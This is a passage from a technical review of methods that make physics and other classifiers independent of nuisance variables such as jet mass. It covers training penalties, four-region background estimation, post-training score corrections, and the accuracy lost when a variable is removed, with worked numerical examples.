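If the score has to be independent of mass, the classifier must accept both types at the same rate. To keep half of the signal using x₁ alone, it must accept at least 15.9% of each type. If the two types are equally common, accepting the second type doubles the background without adding any signal. In the simulation, the version with ℓ = 1 avoided this increase and matched the best classifier that used only x₁. The version with ℓ = 2 also learned a linear dependence, although it could have learned a curved one.

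Kitouni and colleagues then tested the method on Kasieczka and Shih's W jets. They fitted a polynomial to the accepted background and checked whether the fit produced a false signal. Among taggers that passed this test, they estimated that allowing linear or quadratic dependence made a search about 5% more sensitive than an adversary did, and 10–20% more sensitive than the other decorrelation methods. They say the gain depends strongly on the search, for example on the width of the mass range.

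The method also benefits from large batches, and training used 10–20% of the sample at a time. Being able to allow some dependence can be useful for variables other than mass. In *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes*, Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues (2026) judged moment decomposition better suited than distance correlation to an event filter at the LHCb experiment.

### Estimating background from four regions

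When a search has no smooth spectrum with sidebands, physicists can estimate the background with two variables that are independent for background events. A cut on each variable divides the events into four regions. Events in region A pass both cuts, those in B and C pass only one, and those in D pass neither.

If the variables are independent, the fraction of background that passes the first cut is the same whether or not an event passes the second. The background in A is then

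N_A = N_B × N_C / N_D.

Physicists can count the events in B, C and D in real data, so they do not have to rely on simulation to estimate the background in A. Those three regions must contain little signal, or physicists must correct for it.

The estimate is very sensitive to small correlations. Suppose there are 10,000 background events and each cut accepts 10% of them. The table compares independent cuts with cuts whose linear correlation is 0.02.

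| | A | B | C | D | Predicted for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 900 | 900 | 8,100 | 100 |
| Correlation of 0.02 | 118 | 882 | 882 | 8,118 | 96 |

The second row has an excess of 22 events without any signal. The relative error of the prediction, which physicists call nonclosure, is 19%, even though the squared distance correlation between passing one cut and passing the other is only 0.0004. Tighter cuts make the error larger. If each cut accepted 1% of events, the same correlation would nearly triple the background in A.

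It is hard to find two variables by hand that are independent of each other and good at separating signal from background. *ABCDisCo* (2020) uses distance correlation to learn them. In the "single" version, a network learns one score that is independent of an existing variable. In the "double" version, training produces two scores and penalises the distance correlation between them. The double version performed much better in a toy example, with the penalty weight λ set to 1,000 for both.

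### Penalising the error in the prediction

A low distance correlation does not guarantee an accurate prediction for region A. In *Machine learning method for enforcing variable independence in background estimation* (CMS Collaboration, 2025), CMS physicists therefore added the nonclosure itself to the loss. Their method, ABCDisCoTEC, trains two scores with a classification loss for each, a distance correlation penalty and the term

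L_nonclosure = [(N_A N_D − N_B N_C) / (N_A N_D + N_B N_C)]².

Event counts change in jumps, so this term has no useful gradient until each sharp boundary is replaced with a smooth curve. The developers used a steep one. An event exactly on the boundary counts as half an event on each side, while one 0.01 above it on the score scale counts as 0.73 above and 0.27 below. They chose new boundaries at random for each batch so that the prediction would work for many possible cuts.

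If the penalties are too strong, events can cluster in all four corners of the plane. The scores are then independent and the prediction is accurate, but region A is full of background. This happened with ABCDisCoTEC when either penalty exceeded about 10% of the classification loss.

The other failure came from applying the distance correlation penalty only to background. The two scores were independent below 0.5, where nearly all background events lay, but clearly correlated for the few events above 0.5, which matter most for the prediction. Applying the penalty to signal as well prevented this, although it can push some signal out of region A.

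They compared training with a distance correlation penalty, a nonclosure penalty and both together, over a grid of boundaries. Using both penalties gave the lowest average nonclosure and the highest expected significance. With distance correlation alone, more of the boundaries gave high nonclosure and low significance.

Three competing terms are difficult to balance by hand, so the developers also tried a method that minimises the classification loss while keeping the other two terms below chosen limits, and adjusts their weights during training. A limit is easier to interpret than a weight, since a nonclosure of 10% corresponds to an L_nonclosure of about 0.003. They reached a final model in about 10 training runs this way, compared with about 1,000 when they searched for the weights, and the final performance was similar.

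CMS used ABCDisCoTEC in a search for top squarks, hypothetical partners of the top quark. In simulation, nonclosure was below about 20% over most of the plane. To test the method on real data without looking in region A, CMS divided the other regions into sets of four smaller regions. The resulting systematic uncertainty was 3–15%, depending on the event category. For squark masses of 300 to 450 GeV, the expected limits on the signal were about twice as strong as in an earlier CMS search. This compares two complete analyses, so it does not isolate the effect of the penalties.

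### Adding the mass

*Search for resonant production of lepton-enriched semivisible jets in proton-proton collisions* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) extends the method to a search for a heavy particle that decays into jets containing both invisible particles and leptons, such as electrons or muons. The signal would appear as a peak in the transverse mass, a version of the invariant mass that allows for missing momentum.

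They needed to predict the background in region A separately for each mass bin. Their training therefore limited the nonclosure and three distance correlations, one between the two scores and one between each score and the mass. They used batches of 8,192 to 12,288 events.

Even if all three distance correlations are zero, the prediction can fail within a mass bin. Suppose each region contains 100 background events, all light in A and D and all heavy in B and C. Each pair of variables is independent, and the total prediction is correct. But for light events alone, B and C are empty, so the prediction for A is zero instead of 100. The CMS physicists had a safeguard against this, because they chose the boundaries partly by how well the predicted mass spectrum matched the simulated one in each bin.

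The distance correlation between the two scores was 0.001–0.005 for simulated background. The four-region example shows that values this small do not rule out a large error, so the test on real data is more informative. The physicists compared the predicted and observed background in events with a wider angular separation between the jets, where they expected little signal. The table shows the differences in total background for the three trained pairs of scores.

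| Signal | Events | Difference between prediction and data |
|---|---|---|
| Jets rich in all types of lepton | With isolated leptons | 0.1–10% |
| Jets rich in tau leptons | Without isolated leptons | 5–15% |
| Jets rich in tau leptons | With isolated leptons | 1–10% |

They included these differences as systematic uncertainties. The predicted mass spectrum also agreed well with the data, and the search found no significant excess.

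*A Numerical Rosenblatt Method for Forced Variable Independence* (2025) notes that using distance correlation in training for the four-region method reduces the classifier's discriminating power and usually leaves some dependence. It proposes transforming one of the two variables afterwards, without retraining the classifier.

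## Correcting the score after training

Analysts can also leave the trained network unchanged and correct its output. They measure how the scores of background jets vary with mass, then adjust the score or the threshold to cancel the variation. This works with any trained classifier, and a search with a different nuisance variable needs only a new correction.

### Subtracting a slope

The earliest widely used correction applies to a single jet-shape variable. Dolen, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *Thinking outside the ROCs*, called the result a "designed decorrelated tagger". They started with τ₂₁, which is low for jets with two dense regions, and plotted its average for background jets against

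ρ = log(m²/p_T²).

Over part of the range, the average fell along a straight line. Jets in different momentum ranges gave parallel lines with a constant offset. Replacing ρ with ρ′ = log(m²/(p_T μ)), where μ is 1 GeV, brought the lines together, though Dolen and colleagues had no theoretical derivation for this choice. They then fitted the slope M and subtracted it:

τ₂₁′ = τ₂₁ − Mρ′.

In their example, M is −0.08 and the cut is τ₂₁′ < 0.6, which is the same as τ₂₁ < 0.6 − 0.08ρ′. For a jet with a momentum of 350 GeV, the limit on τ₂₁ is 0.48 at a mass of 40 GeV and 0.37 at 80 GeV. The limit is stricter at higher mass because heavier background jets tend to have lower values of τ₂₁.

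To test the correction, Dolen and colleagues fitted a W peak and a background to 5,000 simulated events. The correction reduced the uncertainty on the background from 6% to 3% for jets of 300–400 GeV, where background made up 40% of the sample. With 80% background, the uncertainty fell from 15% to 6% at 500–600 GeV and from 23% to 6% at 1,000–1,100 GeV. CMS physicists later used the corrected variable in *A multi-dimensional search for new heavy resonances* (2019) and reported a significant gain in sensitivity.

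The correction's effect on separation depends on where one measures it. Dolen and colleagues found that the corrected score separated jets of 60–120 GeV slightly better than plain τ₂₁. Bradshaw and colleagues found that it had an AUC of 0.687, 8% lower than plain τ₂₁, and that planing and scaling by principal components both gave better classifiers. Those two methods used neural networks with many inputs, so much of their advantage may come from the extra information.

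Subtracting a fitted line works only if the score's dependence on jet mass is close to linear. A W tagger's average score for background typically rises as jet mass approaches 80 GeV and falls above it. If this hump is symmetric, the best-fitting line is flat, and subtracting it leaves the dependence unchanged. The review *Jet Substructure at the Large Hadron Collider* (2017) concludes that such hand-made corrections do not generalise to classifiers with many inputs.

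Some classifiers with many inputs still depend on mass in a simple way. In *Jet tagging made easy*, Aguilar-Saavedra and Zaldívar (2020) built taggers from weighted sums of the logarithms of up to 23 jet-shape variables and subtracted a single linear term in ρ. The average score became almost flat for the tagger designed for jets with four dense regions, but less flat for those designed for two or three. Even so, the background's mass distribution kept most of its shape after tight cuts.

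A more flexible correction subtracts the average score at each mass, however that average varies with mass. This flattens the average but, as with the adversarial jet tagger, does not make the spread of the scores the same at every mass. If the scores are symmetric around their average, a cut at the average accepts half of the background at every mass, while a tighter cut accepts more background at masses where the spread is wider. Klein and Golling (2022) therefore point out in *Decorrelation with Conditional Normalizing Flows* that this method decorrelates the score only when the cut rejects 50% of the background.

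### A threshold for each mass

Searches use much tighter cuts, so analysts can instead choose the threshold at each mass that accepts a fixed share of the background. Aguilar-Saavedra and colleagues suggested this for neural taggers in 2017. The table shows an example with 10,000 background jets in each of two mass bins.

| Score threshold | Light jets above it | Heavy jets above it |
|---|---|---|
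| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 3% |

A single threshold of 0.6 accepts 500 light jets and 2,000 heavy ones. To accept 5% of each, analysts set the threshold at 0.6 for light jets and 0.8 for heavy ones, which leaves 500 of each. If X(m) is the threshold at mass m, they can also subtract it from the score s and cut the corrected score, s − X(m), at zero.

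This corrected score avoids distorting the mass distribution only at that cut. If analysts raise the cut from 0 to 0.1, the thresholds become 0.7 and 0.9, which accept 100 light jets and 300 heavy ones. This distorts the mass distribution again, because the correction aligned the two score distributions at one point without matching their shapes. For a search that needs a 1% target, analysts have to calculate new thresholds.

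Aguilar-Saavedra (2021), in *Anomaly detection from mass unspecific jet tagging*, calculated such thresholds for a neural tagger at targets of 20%, 10%, 5% and 1%, in bins of 5 GeV in mass and 50 GeV in momentum. To test the 5% thresholds on separate simulated jets, Aguilar-Saavedra drew 2,000 jets from before the cut and 2,000 from after it, and counted how many of each jet's 100 nearest neighbours in mass, momentum and direction came from the same sample. If the cut does not distort the distributions, half of the neighbours should come from the same sample on average. With these thresholds, the average result was within 0.1 standard deviations of the result without a cut, whereas a fixed threshold shifted it by several standard deviations.

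Analysts can also train a network to predict the threshold as a smooth function of mass, a method called quantile regression. For a 5% target, the loss penalizes a score above the predicted threshold 19 times as much as one the same distance below it, so the loss is lowest when 5% of the scores lie above the threshold. Klein and Golling found that their network predicted the thresholds inaccurately but still removed most of the sculpting. This is possible because a threshold that accepts 6% of the background at every mass, instead of 5%, still preserves the background's shape.

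### Thresholds in real searches

CMS physicists have used this method with N₂, another variable that is low for jets with two dense regions. In *Search for low mass vector resonances decaying into quark-antiquark pairs* (CMS Collaboration, 2019), they looked for new particles with masses of 50 to 450 GeV. For each combination of ρ and momentum, they found the value of N₂ below which 5% of simulated background jets fell. They chose 5% because it gave the best sensitivity.

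The background among jets that pass this cut is then estimated from the jets that fail it. If 5% pass at every mass, the number passing in each bin is 5/95 of the number failing. But in real data, the fitted share varied between 4.5% and 6.5%. In a bin of 10,000 background jets, if 6.5% pass, then 650 pass and 9,350 fail, and the 5/95 rule would give 492. The shortfall of 158 jets is about seven times the expected fluctuation.

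The analysis therefore multiplied the ratio by a polynomial in ρ and momentum, and fitted the polynomial and the signal to the data together. This works because the share changed slowly with mass, whereas a signal would appear as a narrow peak. In a test on jets that had failed the cut, the fit showed negligible bias. The search found no new particles.

*Inclusive search for a highly boosted Higgs boson* (2017) set the target at 26%, and *Search for low-mass quark-antiquark resonances produced in association with a photon* (2019) set it at 10%. The photon search also needed a smooth function to allow for differences between its control and signal regions. The method is still in use. *Bump Hunting Inside Jets with Energy Correlators* (2026) recalculated the 10% thresholds to reproduce the photon search and found good agreement.

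### Correcting every threshold at once

A full transformation replaces the score with its rank among background jets of the same mass:

u = F(s | m),

where F(s | m) is the fraction of background jets at mass m with scores of at most s. In the table above, a light jet with a score of 0.6 and a heavy jet with a score of 0.8 both get u = 0.95, because 5% of the background in their own bins scores higher.

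For background with continuous scores, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 at every mass, because u is at most a when s is at or below the a-quantile of the background scores at that mass, which happens with probability a. The corrected background score is therefore independent of mass. A cut at u > 0.95 accepts 5% of the background at every mass, and u > 0.99 accepts 1%.

At any one mass, F never decreases as the score rises, so the correction preserves the ranking of jets with that mass, but it can change the ranking of jets with different masses. In the table, a light jet with a score of 0.7 gets u = 0.99, while a heavy jet with a score of 0.9 gets 0.97. The light jet now ranks higher because a score of at least 0.7 is rarer among light jets than a score of at least 0.9 is among heavy jets.

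Klein and Golling measured both effects on Kasieczka and Shih's simulated W jets. The AUC over all masses fell from 0.90 to 0.84, because the corrected score no longer used mass as evidence. The AUC within narrow mass bins did not change, and its average over the masses of the signal jets was 0.84 before and after the correction.

The correction has to increase with the score at every mass, because independence from mass alone does not make a score useful. If u is uniform, so is 1 − u, so a correction that used u for light jets and 1 − u for heavy jets would still be independent of mass. But a cut at high values would then select the heavy jets that looked least like signal.

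### Estimating the ranks

For a single score, all the methods below are designed to produce the same ranking of events. They differ in how they estimate F(s | m) from a finite sample.

*A Numerical Rosenblatt Method for Forced Variable Independence* takes its name from a 1952 paper by the statistician Murray Rosenblatt. One version divides the background into mass bins with roughly equal numbers of events, then divides each of these into score bins in the same way, and interpolates between them. The other version uses a weighted fraction:

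F(s | m) ≈ Σᵢ K(m − mᵢ)[sᵢ ≤ s] / Σᵢ K(m − mᵢ).

The square bracket is 1 if background event i has a score of at most s, and 0 otherwise. K is a bell-shaped weight that is largest for events with masses near m. If K is too narrow, the estimate depends on only a few events. If it is too wide, it mixes jets of different masses and leaves some of the mass dependence in place.

Klein and Golling used a conditional normalizing flow, a neural network f(s, m) that invertibly maps the score s at each mass m to a value between 0 and 1. Training on background jets maximises the average of log(∂f/∂s). Since f can rise by only 1 in total, this average is higher when f rises steeply where scores are common. It is highest when the slope ∂f/∂s equals the density p(s | m), which makes f equal to F(s | m).

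Chakravarti, Kania and colleagues (2024), in *Robust semi-parametric signal detection in particle physics*, used optimal transport, which looks for the smallest change that turns one distribution into another. For one score, the answer has a simple form:

T(s, m) = F⁻¹(F(s | m)),

where F without the condition refers to background of all masses. It first finds the jet's rank at its own mass, then gives it the score with that rank in the whole background. In the table, the light jet at 0.6 and the heavy jet at 0.8 would both get a score just above 0.7. Among all corrections that make the score independent of mass and keep its overall distribution, this one has the smallest mean squared change.

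They estimated F(s | m) with kernel weights and found that the best kernel width varied with mass, so for the W jets they chose a separate width for each of four mass ranges.

### Classifiers with several outputs

Ranking is straightforward for one score but not for a list of scores, such as the probabilities that a jet came from a top quark, a W or Z boson, or an ordinary quark or gluon. Algren, Golling and Raine (2023), in *Decorrelation using Optimal Transport*, trained a network whose output is a convex function of the scores and used the function's gradient as the correction. Such a gradient is increasing in one dimension, and in several dimensions it has an analogous property that prevents the correction from scrambling the scores.

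For a single score, the flow sculpted the background somewhat less than optimal transport did, although the two were comparable at very high background rejection. With three outputs, optimal transport sculpted the background less and kept more of the signal. The flow's AUC within mass bins also fell significantly, because an invertible function of several variables can still reorder events. Algren and colleagues compared their method only with flows, not with a training penalty.

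### Comparisons with training penalties

Klein and Golling trained networks with distance correlation and moment decomposition penalties, at strengths from 0 to 300, and then corrected the networks' outputs with flows. The flows gave a significantly better trade-off between sculpting and background rejection than the penalties alone. Using both gave the best results, which approached the limit set by random fluctuations. Klein and Golling suggest that the outputs of a network trained without a penalty can depend on mass in a way that is too complicated for a flow to learn easily.

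Their penalised networks were harder to decorrelate than the original ones, partly because the training schedule was different. They therefore repeated the test with Kasieczka and Shih's code, and the flow again reduced the sculpting significantly.

Chakravarti and colleagues compared their correction with distance correlation, moment decomposition, an adversary and planing. At an R50 of about 10, the correction sculpted the background less than the other methods did. Distance correlation and moment decomposition could sculpt it even less, but at a lower R50. The correction was applied to a random forest, while the other results came from an earlier paper, so the comparison does not isolate the correction's effect. Small changes to the mass bins also changed 1/JSD, the measure of sculpting.

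They also tried partial corrections, which average the original and corrected scores. Giving more weight to the original score increased the sculpting much faster than it improved background rejection, so they recommend the full correction for a peak search.

The Rosenblatt paper compared two versions of its correction with a distance correlation penalty on simulated pairs of jets, using the mass of the pair as the nuisance variable. The comparison included 210 networks trained with the penalty, ten at each of 21 strengths. Many collapsed to an AUC of about 0.5, and only one matched the corrected scores' low dependence on mass without collapsing. Both corrections kept nearly all of the original network's AUC. However, each penalised network was trained for at most about 270 weight updates, so longer training might have helped.

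The same paper used the scores to estimate background from four regions. At the best of 10,000 pairs of cuts, the relative error was 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ and 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ for the two corrections, 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ for distance correlation and 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ for the uncorrected network. These figures are weak evidence about the methods, because with so many pairs to choose from, one is likely to give almost the right answer by chance. The corrected scores also gave small errors over a much larger share of the pairs, which is a more useful result.

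### Learning the correction from the wrong background

A correction depends on how well the background sample used to calculate it matches the real background. Simulation can be wrong. In the CMS search, for example, the share of jets passing the 5% cut varied in real data. The mixture of quark and gluon jets can also differ, and because the two types have different scores, thresholds calculated for one mixture may not suit another. Aguilar-Saavedra dealt with this by training a tagger to separate the two types and setting two thresholds in each bin, so that the same share of quark jets and of gluon jets passed.

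Deriving the correction from real data avoids the errors of simulation, but the data may contain signal. Suppose a mass bin holds 10,000 background jets and 100 signal jets, while its neighbours hold 10,000 background jets each. If analysts set the thresholds so that 5% of all jets pass in each bin, 505 pass in the signal bin and 500 in each neighbour, however good the tagger is. The correction therefore removes the peak that the tagger should have produced. Analysts can avoid this by learning the correction from sidebands or a control region, but they have to assume that it also holds in the signal region.

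Chakravarti and colleagues tested a mismatch of this kind. They searched for a simulated particle of about 400 GeV that decays to two Higgs bosons and then to four bottom quarks. They used background events with three bottom-quark jets to learn the classifier and the correction, then applied both to background with four. The corrected score produced no visible sculpting, and the search's false alarm rate stayed within its 5% limit. But cutting on the corrected score did not improve the search's chance of finding the signal, although it had when the training and test backgrounds matched. Cutting on the uncorrected score reduced that chance.

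### Rare scores and lost information

Thresholds for tight cuts are estimated from the highest scores, where there are few background events. With 4,000 background jets in a bin, a 5% threshold has only about 200 jets above it, and the share of new background jets that pass will typically be off by about 7% of its value. For a 1% threshold, the error is about 16%. These errors vary independently between bins, so they can create small false peaks. Aguilar-Saavedra enlarged sparsely filled bins in the version with separate quark and gluon thresholds, but still had too few simulated jets for a 1% target.

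The adaptive grid has a similar limit. The version that worked best on the pairs of jets divided 25,000 background events among 65 mass bins with 64 score bins each, or about six events per bin. The top score bin covers the highest 1.6% of scores at each mass, and the method can only interpolate within it. Flows and kernels give smoother corrections, but they must still estimate the shape of the tail from a few events. Klein and Golling also note that their method does not explicitly require the corrected mass distribution to be smooth.

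Finally, the correction cannot add information that the network failed to learn. This does not matter for an ideal classifier, because the mass factor in the likelihood ratio is constant at a fixed mass, so the score already ranks jets by the conditional factor, as a peak search needs. But a real network has limited capacity and training data. If it learned to give every jet at 60 GeV a score near zero because of its mass, it may have learned little about which of those jets look like W bosons. The correction would spread their scores evenly between 0 and 1, but the jets would still be poorly ranked. Chakravarti and colleagues also warn that training the classifier and the correction separately may lose some power to detect a signal.

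## What is lost when the variable is removed

If a nuisance variable helps to separate the classes, making a classifier ignore it lowers accuracy on data like the training data. Whether this matters depends on how people use the score, since a less accurate tagger can still give a more precise measurement. However, a tagger that seems to remove an uncertainty may only make it harder to detect.

### Lost accuracy

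A W tagger whose score has to be independent of mass cannot use the mass factor in the likelihood ratio or what its other inputs reveal about mass. Suppose 80% of signal jets and 20% of background jets are heavy. Suppose also that, in both classes, 90% of heavy jets and 10% of light jets contain many particles. Then 74% of signal jets contain many particles, compared with 26% of background jets, so the particle count alone classifies 74% of a balanced sample correctly. Among jets of the same mass, however, the count does not separate signal from background, so it is useless to a tagger whose score has to be independent of mass.

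Part of this loss does not affect a peak search, because the search still uses the mass in its final histogram. When Klein and Golling corrected a W tagger, its AUC over all masses combined fell, but its AUC within narrow mass bins did not. So the fall in the AUC of Andrews and colleagues' photon network is not enough to determine how much a search would lose.

In an extreme case, making a classifier's scores independent of the nuisance variable removes all of its ability to separate signal from background. *Uncertainty Aware Learning for High Energy Physics* describes a simulation in which each event is a point on a plane. Signal events cluster around a point on a circle at an unknown angle z, and background events cluster around the opposite point. Background at angle z therefore looks exactly like signal at z + 180°. If the signal's scores have the same distribution at every angle, the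 background's scores must have that distribution too, and the classifier does no better than chance. If the angle were known, the AUC would be 0.978.

Accuracy on data like the training data is also a poor guide if the link between the nuisance and the class will change. In the earlier two-hospital example, a classifier that used only the hospital would be right for 80% of the training scans. If the hospitals swapped patient mixes, it would be right for 20%.

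### Why a less accurate tagger can measure better

The significance of a signal depends on how well physicists know the background. If s signal and b background events pass a cut, and the expected background has a relative uncertainty δ, the significance is approximately

s / √(b + (δb)²).

The first term under the root comes from random fluctuations, and the second from uncertainty in the expected background. Suppose tagger A rejects more background but sculpts its mass distribution, so physicists must rely on an imperfect simulation. Tagger B's output is independent of mass, so they can estimate the background from sidebands.

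| | Signal kept | Background kept | Background uncertainty | Significance if δ were 0 | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagger A | 50 | 200 | 30% | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Tagger B | 50 | 500 | 2% | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Tagger B keeps two and a half times as much background as Tagger A but gives the better measurement. Tagger A would match it only if physicists could reduce A's background uncertainty to 10%.

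More data would widen the difference. With a hundred times as many events and the same relative uncertainties, A's significance would rise only from 0.81 to 0.83, because fluctuations were not its main limitation, while B's would rise from 2.0 to 4.9. Shimmin and colleagues also found that their adversary helped much more when the background uncertainty δ was larger.

Sometimes it is best not to cut at all. Suppose there are 100 signal events on a background of 1,000 that physicists know exactly, which gives a significance of 3.2. A cut that keeps 60% of the signal and 20% of the background raises this to 4.2. But if the fraction of background that passes the cut is uncertain by 10% of its value, the significance is only 2.4. The cut helps only if that uncertainty is below about 6%.

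Measures such as the AUC do not account for δ. Dorigo and de Castro Manzano illustrate the problem with a simple model in which the background's shape is uncertain. Changing the shape moves the best threshold and changes the significance at that threshold. They add that a nuisance parameter can change which of two classifiers is better.

### A bound on accuracy

There is a mathematical limit on accuracy when the nuisance is a group, such as a hospital's patients, and the positive label is more common in one group than in another. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a classifier's yes-or-no predictions are independent of the group, then

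e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|,

where e₀ and e₁ are the error rates in the two groups and p₀ and p₁ are their base rates, the fractions of each group with a positive label.

Independence means that the classifier predicts positive for the same fraction q of each group. If q differs from p₀, the classifier makes too many or too few positive predictions in group 0, so e₀ is at least |q − p₀|. Similarly, e₁ is at least |q − p₁|. These two distances add up to at least |p₀ − p₁|, so e₀ + e₁ is also at least |p₀ − p₁|.

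Suppose 90% of patients at a specialist clinic and 10% at a screening centre have a disease, and a classifier must flag the same fraction q of patients at both sites. The two sites' error rates must then add up to at least 80%, so at least one site has an error rate of 40% or more. This holds even if the scans show perfectly who is ill. With q = 0.5, the classifier has to miss at least 40 sick patients out of every 100 people at the clinic and wrongly flag at least 40 healthy ones out of every 100 at the centre. With q = 0.9, it can be right about everyone at the clinic, but it is wrong about at least 80% of people at the centre. If the centre supplied only 5% of all patients, the overall error rate could be as low as 4% despite the 80% error rate there.

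Partial independence weakens the bound. If the fractions of positive predictions in the two groups differ by d, their error rates must add up to at least |p₀ − p₁| − d.

The bound no longer applies if the predictions only have to be independent of the group within each class. A perfect classifier meets this condition because it flags every sick patient and no healthy one at both sites, even though it flags 90% of patients at the clinic and 10% at the centre. Similarly, a perfect W tagger can be independent of mass within the background because it gives every background jet the lowest score. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that requiring equal error rates in the two groups also allows a perfect classifier.

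The within-class condition has another drawback for real classifiers, which make mistakes. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of sick patients and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones at both sites. A positive prediction is then right 97% of the time at the clinic but only 31% of the time at the screening centre, so a doctor would still need to know which site it came from. Zhao and Gordon cite a theorem by Chouldechova that, when base rates differ, an imperfect yes-or-no classifier cannot satisfy the within-class condition and also make positive predictions equally reliable at both sites.

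Zhao and Gordon also trained networks on US census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, using an adversary to remove information about gender. About 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earned that much, so if the predictions were fully independent of gender, the error rates for men and women would add up to at least 19.7%.

| Weight of the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Difference in positive predictions |
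|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9% |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0% |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2% |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8% |

The errors rose as the predictions became more independent of gender, but the theorem does not explain why. The network without an adversary already had a sum of 27.5%, well above the bound. A weight of 5 removed more than four-fifths of the difference between men and women and added 0.9 percentage points to the overall error. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points but removed almost none of the remaining difference.

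### Losing accuracy without losing information

Removing a feature can lower accuracy even if the other inputs contain all of its information. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) traces this effect to limited training data. With fewer training examples than features, many models fit the data perfectly, and removing a feature changes which one training selects.

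They show this with a linear model. Suppose the label y and the unwanted feature s both depend on three other features:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃

s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃.

The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0, so y = 2 and s = 1. Khani and Liang assume that, among the weights that fit the data, training finds those with the smallest sum of squares. Without s, the model puts a weight of 2 on z₁. With s, it puts a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². It therefore predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃.

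| New example | True label | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₂ = 1, others 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| z₃ = 1, others 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Using s happens to give the right weight for z₂ and the wrong one for z₃. Removing s therefore harms people who differ mainly in z₂ and helps those who differ mainly in z₃. Developers could not have predicted these effects from the training example, because it contains no information about either feature. Khani and Liang also prove that removing s can help or harm even when the data are balanced so that s is independent of the label.

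Similar effects have been found in neural networks. One experiment trained networks on 1,000 labelled photographs of celebrities to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. One network also received a label for whether the person was wearing earrings.

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with earrings label | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
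| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy fell by one percentage point, but it rose by 26 points in one group and fell by 11 in another. The photographs still showed the earrings, so the second network may have used them too. The experiment measures the effect of deleting an input, which is different from making the score independent of it.

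Khani and Liang replaced 17 identity words in online comments with a neutral token. Overall accuracy at detecting toxic comments fell only from 90.1% to 89.0%. But for comments containing the word "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic ones and rose by 19 points on non-toxic ones. Some of the drop may come from biased labels, since raters had marked a comment as toxic simply for calling a user gay.

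Removing one unwanted feature can also make a model rely more on another. In a linear example with two such features, removing one raised the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1. In the lipstick experiment, a network that received both hair colour and earrings as extra inputs correctly classified 37.0% of people who wore only earrings. Without the hair-colour input, accuracy on this group fell to 33.3%.

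More training data should reduce losses of this kind. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the gap between networks with and without the unwanted feature shrank as Khani and Liang added examples. They also labelled 50,000 more photographs using the network that had the earrings label, then trained a new network on these photographs without giving it the earrings label. The new network was 83.2% accurate overall and correctly classified 58.7% of people who wore only earrings, so it recovered most of the lost accuracy while keeping nearly all of that group's gain.

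### When the uncertainty only looks smaller

In the example above, sidebands in real data justified the smaller uncertainty for tagger B, but physicists do not always have such a check. They cannot calculate from first principles how quarks and gluons turn into the particles in a jet, so simulation programs use approximate models. Physicists often estimate the resulting uncertainty by comparing two programs, such as Pythia and Herwig, and treating the difference between their predictions as one standard deviation.

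A tagger can be trained to give the same results for jets simulated with Pythia and with Herwig. Ghosh and Nachman (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*, tested how this affects the real uncertainty. They trained a W tagger on seven jet properties, along with an adversary trained to predict from the tagger's score which of the two programs had produced a jet. They then applied the tagger to jets from a third program, Sherpa, which were not used to train either network.

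At a signal efficiency of 10%, adversarial training of the tagger reduced the difference in background rejection between Pythia and Herwig from about 40% to about 20%, but hardly changed the difference between Pythia and Sherpa. The adversarial tagger also rejected less background, so the analysis lost accuracy without a matching reduction in the real uncertainty.

Suppose a cut leaves 100 background events in Pythia, 140 in Herwig and 130 in real data. If physicists use the difference between the two programs as the uncertainty on Pythia's prediction, they will quote 40%, which covers the actual error of 30%. If adversarial training then lowers Herwig's count to 120 and leaves the other two unchanged, they will quote 20% for a prediction that is still wrong by 30%. This can happen because the adversary can penalise only the differences between the programs, not the errors they share.

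Ghosh and Nachman found the same problem with an uncertainty that varies continuously. Calculations of particle collisions use an infinite sum, which physicists cut off after the first few terms. The result depends on an arbitrary energy scale, and physicists usually halve and double this scale to estimate the error from the missing terms. Adversarial training at least halved the sensitivity of a classifier for top-quark events to the scale, but the classifier lost about half its background rejection. When Ghosh and Nachman added the next term to the calculation, the classifier's performance still changed by at least as much as it had without adversarial training.

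Adding Sherpa to the training would not solve the problem, because the training could always leave out another variation. Ghosh and Nachman therefore advise against decorrelating a classifier from theory uncertainties until physicists know the full set of parameters behind them. This objection does not apply in the same way to jet mass, because physicists can measure it for every event and check its distribution after a cut.

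Duarte and colleagues explain that training on an imperfect simulation can make a classifier worse without biasing the result. The systematic uncertainty comes from a mismatch between the data used to measure the classifier's performance and the data it is applied to, which is why physicists calibrate classifiers with real data where they can.

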